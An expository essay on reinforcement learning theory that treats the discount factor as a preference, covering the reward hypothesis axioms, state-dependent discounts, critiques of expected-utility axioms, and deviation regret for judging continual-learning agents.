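Naik, Sutton and their colleagues treat γ as a setting of the learning algorithm and a high average reward as the goal. But γ can also be read as a preference. Someone with a γ of 0.8 would rather have 9 today than 10 tomorrow, and someone with a γ of 0.95 would rather wait, so the two want different things.

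Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. His wording doesn't mention a discount. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals the hypothesis covers, and their answer includes a discount.

### When does a preference contain a discount?

Bowling and colleagues start with a person's preferences, before specifying any environment. The person compares finite histories, and also lotteries that produce one of several histories with given probabilities. Each step of a history, called a transition, is an observation followed by an action. The result requires five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory of the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

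| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
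| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same transition t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 |

The fifth axiom seems to need a scale for measuring strength of preference, but choices between lotteries are enough. Write t·A for A with the transition t in front, and ∼ for indifference. The axiom is then

1/(1+γ(t)) chance of t·A, otherwise B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) chance of t·B, otherwise A.

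For example, let t be a day on which a robot stands idle, A a successful delivery and B a failed one. If γ(t) is 0.9, then 1/(1+γ(t)) is about 52.6%. The first lottery gives a 52.6% chance of an idle day followed by a success, and otherwise an immediate failure. The second gives a 52.6% chance of an idle day followed by a failure, and otherwise an immediate success.

Suppose a success is worth 10, a success after an idle day is worth 9, and failures and idle days are worth nothing. Both lotteries are then worth about 4.74, and an owner who is indifferent between them has a discount of 0.9 for that day. If the owner is indifferent when the chances are 50–50, γ(t) is 1, and the owner doesn't mind which of the two histories the idle day delays.

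Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that the utility u of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The main step of the proof is short. The first four axioms give a utility whose expected value ranks the lotteries, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Now apply the fifth axiom with A equal to h and B equal to the empty history. The two lotteries have equal expected utility, so

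u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) = r(t)/(1+γ(t)) + γ(t) · u(h)/(1+γ(t)),

and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives the formula. For a history of three transitions, applying it repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ(t) is the same number for every transition, this is the ordinary discounted sum.

Without the fifth axiom, we could still define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes. But that reward might depend on the entire history, which the agent would then have to remember. The fifth axiom ensures that the reward depends only on the latest transition.

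### Changing γ changes the goal

In this theorem, the person's preference determines the discount. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the preference unchanged, but changing γ(t) alters it unless the person is indifferent between all histories. This is true whether or not the environment is ergodic, because the person ranks histories before anyone specifies an environment.

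In the ergodic two-state warehouse, for example, an owner with a γ of 0.8 who starts with full shelves is right to prefer clearing them, although selling steadily has the higher average reward. The result that γ drops out doesn't apply here because this owner evaluates the history that begins today, not a long-run average.

The theorem doesn't favour discounting over average reward either, because γ(t) can be 1 everywhere. Bowling and colleagues compare policies over longer and longer histories and prefer the one whose total eventually stays ahead. When γ(t) is 1, the policy with the higher average reward wins, because its total eventually overtakes the other's. If the averages are equal, the policy with the higher bias wins. The goal that Naik and colleagues recommend is therefore also a preference of this kind.

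The remaining dispute is whether a particular γ below 1 expresses anyone's preference. Suppose a robot acts once a second and its algorithm uses a γ of 0.99. If that γ were a preference, a reward ten minutes away would be worth 0.24% of the same reward now. Few owners want that, so a γ of this size is almost certainly a setting of the algorithm. An owner who pays interest, however, does have a discount, and tuning it to make learning easier would change the task.

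One system can contain both kinds of discount. Bowling and colleagues also cover cases where the preference belongs to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. The designer can send the agent rewards that already include the preferred discount. The agent's algorithm then uses a separate γ, chosen for how well it helps the agent learn.

### Preferences that no fixed discount can represent

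The theorem allows the discount to vary from one transition to another, and some reasonable preferences require this. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

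Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that end on the low path. The values for these routes in the table below are illustrative, but they reproduce the results he reports for γ = 0.9.

| Route | Preferred utility | Utility with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, jump one step later | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, start jumping at once | 70 | 70 |
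| From the high path, start jumping one step later | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

With γ fixed at 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80, or −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/0.1, or −20. For the high path, the reward is −3 per step and the total is −30. The model therefore ranks the two paths in the wrong order. Changing γ doesn't help, because staying forever is always worth 80 − 10/(1−γ) on the middle path and 70 − 10/(1−γ) on the high path.

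A varying discount solves the problem. If each step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and each step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, then all the utilities match the preferred ones.

Pitis derives varying discounts from seven axioms of his own. These allow some discounts above 1, provided the agent discounts the future in the long run, whereas Bowling and colleagues cap the discount at 1. He also shows that a model with a fixed γ below 1 can always match the utility of the best policy. In the cliff example, the fixed-γ model correctly values every route the best policy could take, so an agent that finds this policy will behave correctly. An agent that can't jump, however, will wrongly rate the middle path above the high one. This error matters under function approximation, when the agent may be unable to achieve the best policy.

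### Doubts about the axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that any goal expressed as a reward function of this kind must satisfy all five axioms, and they question two of them. Abel also co-authored the theorem.

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. The axiom doesn't allow for this, because being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them.

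The other is independence, which rules out goals that are sensitive to risk. The best-known evidence against it comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so independence requires the same choice both times. Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave when pursuing them. That answer works if the people in the experiment would call their choices a mistake, but not everyone does.

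Independence also excludes some goals with constraints. For example, an owner may want as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below one a year. What the robot should do now can then depend on how risky its behaviour would have been if events had gone differently. Bowling and colleagues find this dependence much harder to defend than a simple violation of independence.

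Abel and colleagues don't object to the fifth axiom, but some ordinary goals violate it. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to alternate between two routes so that neither wears out. After a day on route 1, the owner prefers route 2 for the next day, and vice versa. A discount can weaken a preference about tomorrow but can't reverse it, so no γ(t) fits both cases. The usual fix is to include the last route in the robot's observations. Similarly, if the horizon grows with age, the observations must include a clock.

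### Judging an agent that can't go back

Reading γ as a preference gives it a meaning without any assumption about ergodicity. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) build on this reading in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* to judge agents in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent should never stop adapting.

They argue that ergodic assumptions are a poor fit for such problems. An agent in the real world can't reset it or return to an earlier state, just as a reader can't return to the state they were in before reading a sentence. Go does allow such returns, because a player can start a new game and repeat the moves, but an agent that has learned to play Go well can stop learning. Continual learning is useful when the world keeps changing, or is so much larger than the agent that it appears to change. If the agent can't get from any state to any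 other, a high average reward may also show only that it was lucky to end up in a good region.

The argument about returning to states is less decisive than it looks, because useful descriptions of a history can recur even if the exact history never does. No two mornings at a warehouse are identical, for example, but "full" and "bare" may describe everything that matters for its sales. The argument about luck is stronger because it applies even when the agent's description of its situation is perfect.

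Elelimy and colleagues replace the Markov decision process with a history process, in which, as in Hutter's work, the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent sorts histories into a finite number of internal states, which need not capture everything relevant about the past. A policy chooses actions based on these states, and a learning rule, σ, chooses a policy based on the whole history. After each history, the agent faces a new environment that consists of everything that could still happen. Elelimy and colleagues call these environments worlds and ask how well the agent is adapted to the worlds it actually reaches.

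### Deviation regret

To answer that question, they compare the agent with systematically altered versions of itself. A deviation, φ, is a rule that replaces each policy the agent chooses with another one. For example, it could change the action in one internal state, or replace every policy with the same fixed policy. Let Gₜ be the discounted sum of the H rewards that begin at step t,

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + … (H terms),

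where H is large enough that γ to the power H is negligible. The deviation regret after T steps is

(1/T) · Σₜ ( E[ Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁ ] − E[ Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁ ] ), with t running from 1 to T.

In both expectations, hₜ₋₁ is the history the agent actually reached just before step t. The first expectation, the deviation return, is the return the agent could expect if it applied the deviation from that point on. The second is the agent's own expected return from the same point. A positive difference means the agent would have done better to deviate. The formula averages this difference over every step of the agent's life so far.

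The discount restarts at each step, so the next reward always has a weight of 1, however old the agent is. Elelimy and colleagues restart it so that all worlds count equally. The five axioms support part of this choice. They imply that if γ is positive, a person ranks the possible continuations the same way whatever has already happened, so it makes sense to apply the same γ at every age. Giving each moment equal weight in the average doesn't follow from the axioms and is a separate decision about how to judge a long life.

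Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, call an agent hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each one tends to zero. A bad deviation can have negative regret forever, so the sensible requirement is that no deviation in the set has positive regret in the long run. Hindsight rationality comes from work by Dustin Morrill and colleagues on repeated games.

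### Why γ matters even though every moment counts equally

When every moment of one life counts equally, the average of the agent's own discounted returns approaches its average reward divided by 1−γ, so γ only changes the scale. This doesn't hold for the deviation returns, because the formula computes each one along a new branch from the agent's actual history at that step, and the agent never follows these branches.

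Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states. In either state, the agent can stay or switch to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and switching gives a reward of −10. Suppose the agent always stays in state 1, and the deviation is to switch to state 2 and stay there. As H grows without limit, the agent's return at every step approaches 1/(1−γ), and the deviation return approaches −10 + 2γ/(1−γ).

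| γ | Agent's return | Deviation return | Deviation regret | Agent's return times 1−γ | Deviation return times 1−γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −8 | −10 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 28 | 8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 188 | 88 | 1 | 1.88 |

After scaling by 1−γ, the agent's own return is 1 at every γ, but the deviation return varies with γ. Every branch starts in state 1, so the reward of −10 comes immediately at full weight, while the later rewards in state 2 are discounted. The regret is positive only when γ is above 11/12, or about 0.917. An agent that really switched would receive the −10 once and then earn 2 per step forever, so switching gives a higher average reward whatever the value of γ.

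Elelimy and colleagues contrast their result with the section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the futility of discounting in continuing problems. They attribute the difference to the textbook's use of a stationary distribution, which requires ergodicity. But γ matters here even when the problem is ergodic. In the ergodic warehouse at γ = 0.8, an agent that sells steadily has the highest possible average reward, yet its regret for not clearing the shelves is 8.33 − 8.00 = 0.33 every day. An agent that always clears the shelves earns less, but its regret for not selling steadily is −0.30, so by this measure it has nothing to correct.

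The meaning of deviation regret therefore depends on why γ was chosen. If γ expresses what the owner wants, the steady agent in the warehouse should change its policy. But if someone chose γ to make learning easier, the positive regret is an effect of that choice.

### Can an agent know how it would have done?

The deviation returns describe futures that didn't happen, but Elelimy and colleagues argue that an agent can estimate them if it acts randomly enough. Using importance sampling, the agent looks for stretches of its own experience in which it happened to act as the deviation would have, and gives them extra weight to make up for their rarity. The weight is the probability of those actions under the deviation, divided by their probability under the agent's own policy.

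The estimate provably approaches the true regret if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability at every step. But this can take a very long time. Suppose the deviation always takes an action that the agent takes only 10% of the time. The agent matches the deviation for ten steps in a row once in 10 billion tries, and each such match has a weight of 10 billion. With γ at 0.99, the relevant stretches are hundreds of steps long, so matches are much rarer still.

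Meeting the condition is also dangerous when some choices are irreversible. To collect the data, the delivery robot would have to keep taking the route that eventually destroys it.

Elelimy and colleagues used PPO to control a simulated swimmer that never reset, in ten runs of 50 million steps each. Every agent learned for a while but failed within about 20 million steps. For the deviations, they used policies that each agent's network had represented earlier in training. When an agent was failing, the best of these policies almost always had a higher return from the same point.

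A falling average reward would also have revealed the failures, but deviation regret showed in addition that a better policy was available from where the agent was and that the agent's network could represent it. Such comparisons are easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can try several futures from one point, but an agent in the real world would have to rely on importance sampling.

### Would different behaviour have led to different situations?

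A second objection is that an agent that had always followed the deviation would have met different situations. A measure called policy regret accounts for this by comparing the agent with the whole life it would have had. In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in state 2, explores, and ends up in state 1. At γ = 0.5, policy regret compares it with an agent that never left state 2, whose discounted value is 4. Deviation regret compares it with what it can still achieve from state 1, a value of 2.

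Elelimy and colleagues defend the narrower comparison. The agent couldn't have known that staying in state 2 was best, because state 1 might have had much higher rewards. Once it is in state 1, it can only change how it acts there. Their measure is how much the agent would prefer to have acted differently in the situations it actually met, which also avoids guessing how an unobserved life would have gone.

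This defence is convincing for mistakes the agent couldn't have avoided, but avoidable mistakes have just as little effect on the measure. In the one-way choice at γ = 0.99, an agent that takes the quick action instead of the patient one has a regret of 14.8 at the first step. It is then stuck in a state where every policy earns the same, so its regret at each later step is 0. Its average regret is 0.015 after 1,000 steps and keeps shrinking toward zero, even if the agent knew from the start where both actions led.

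An agent might reduce its regret by moving to a place where there is nothing to learn. Elelimy and colleagues suggest letting the horizon H grow slowly over time, so that an agent in such a place eventually has regret for not leaving. If no deviation offers an improvement, they say, the agent is doing the best it can in its world. A longer horizon helps only if the agent has a way out. It also makes importance sampling harder, because the stretches of matching actions have to be longer.

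### A measure that does not rank agents

Elelimy and colleagues accept a third objection. Each agent creates its own sequence of situations, so a lower deviation regret doesn't make one agent better than another.

They illustrate this with an agent that begins by choosing left or right without any information. Going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that goes left will soon win every game and collect more reward than an excellent learner that goes right and gradually learns to win most of its games. Expected reward therefore ranks the agents by their first, uninformed choice. Deviation regret instead measures whether each agent has adapted well to the games it is playing, but it can't rank the two.

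They believe a partial ranking may be possible, and accept that benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted return. Deviation regret is therefore better for checking whether a particular agent is missing an available improvement than for choosing which agent to build or deploy.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) support deviation regret in *Position*, a paper presented at a major machine learning conference. They argue that agents should keep learning after deployment if they still receive a reward signal and can't find or represent the best policy. All three work at the same institute as most of the researchers who proposed the measure, so their support isn't independent.

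They adopt the history process and recommend deviation regret as one alternative to average reward. They say a problem should be at least weakly communicating for average reward to be meaningful, and that real systems often break this condition when they shut down, fail irreversibly or lose users for good. The commercial results they cite use more familiar measures. They report that Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, had a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions, and that Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders brought in more than $30 million in additional annual revenue.

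Behdin and colleagues also expect goals to change during deployment, as regulations or owners' priorities change. If the discount is part of the goal, γ may change too. The formula for deviation regret has only one γ and one reward function, so it doesn't specify whether to judge an old decision by the agent's goal at the time or by its current goal.
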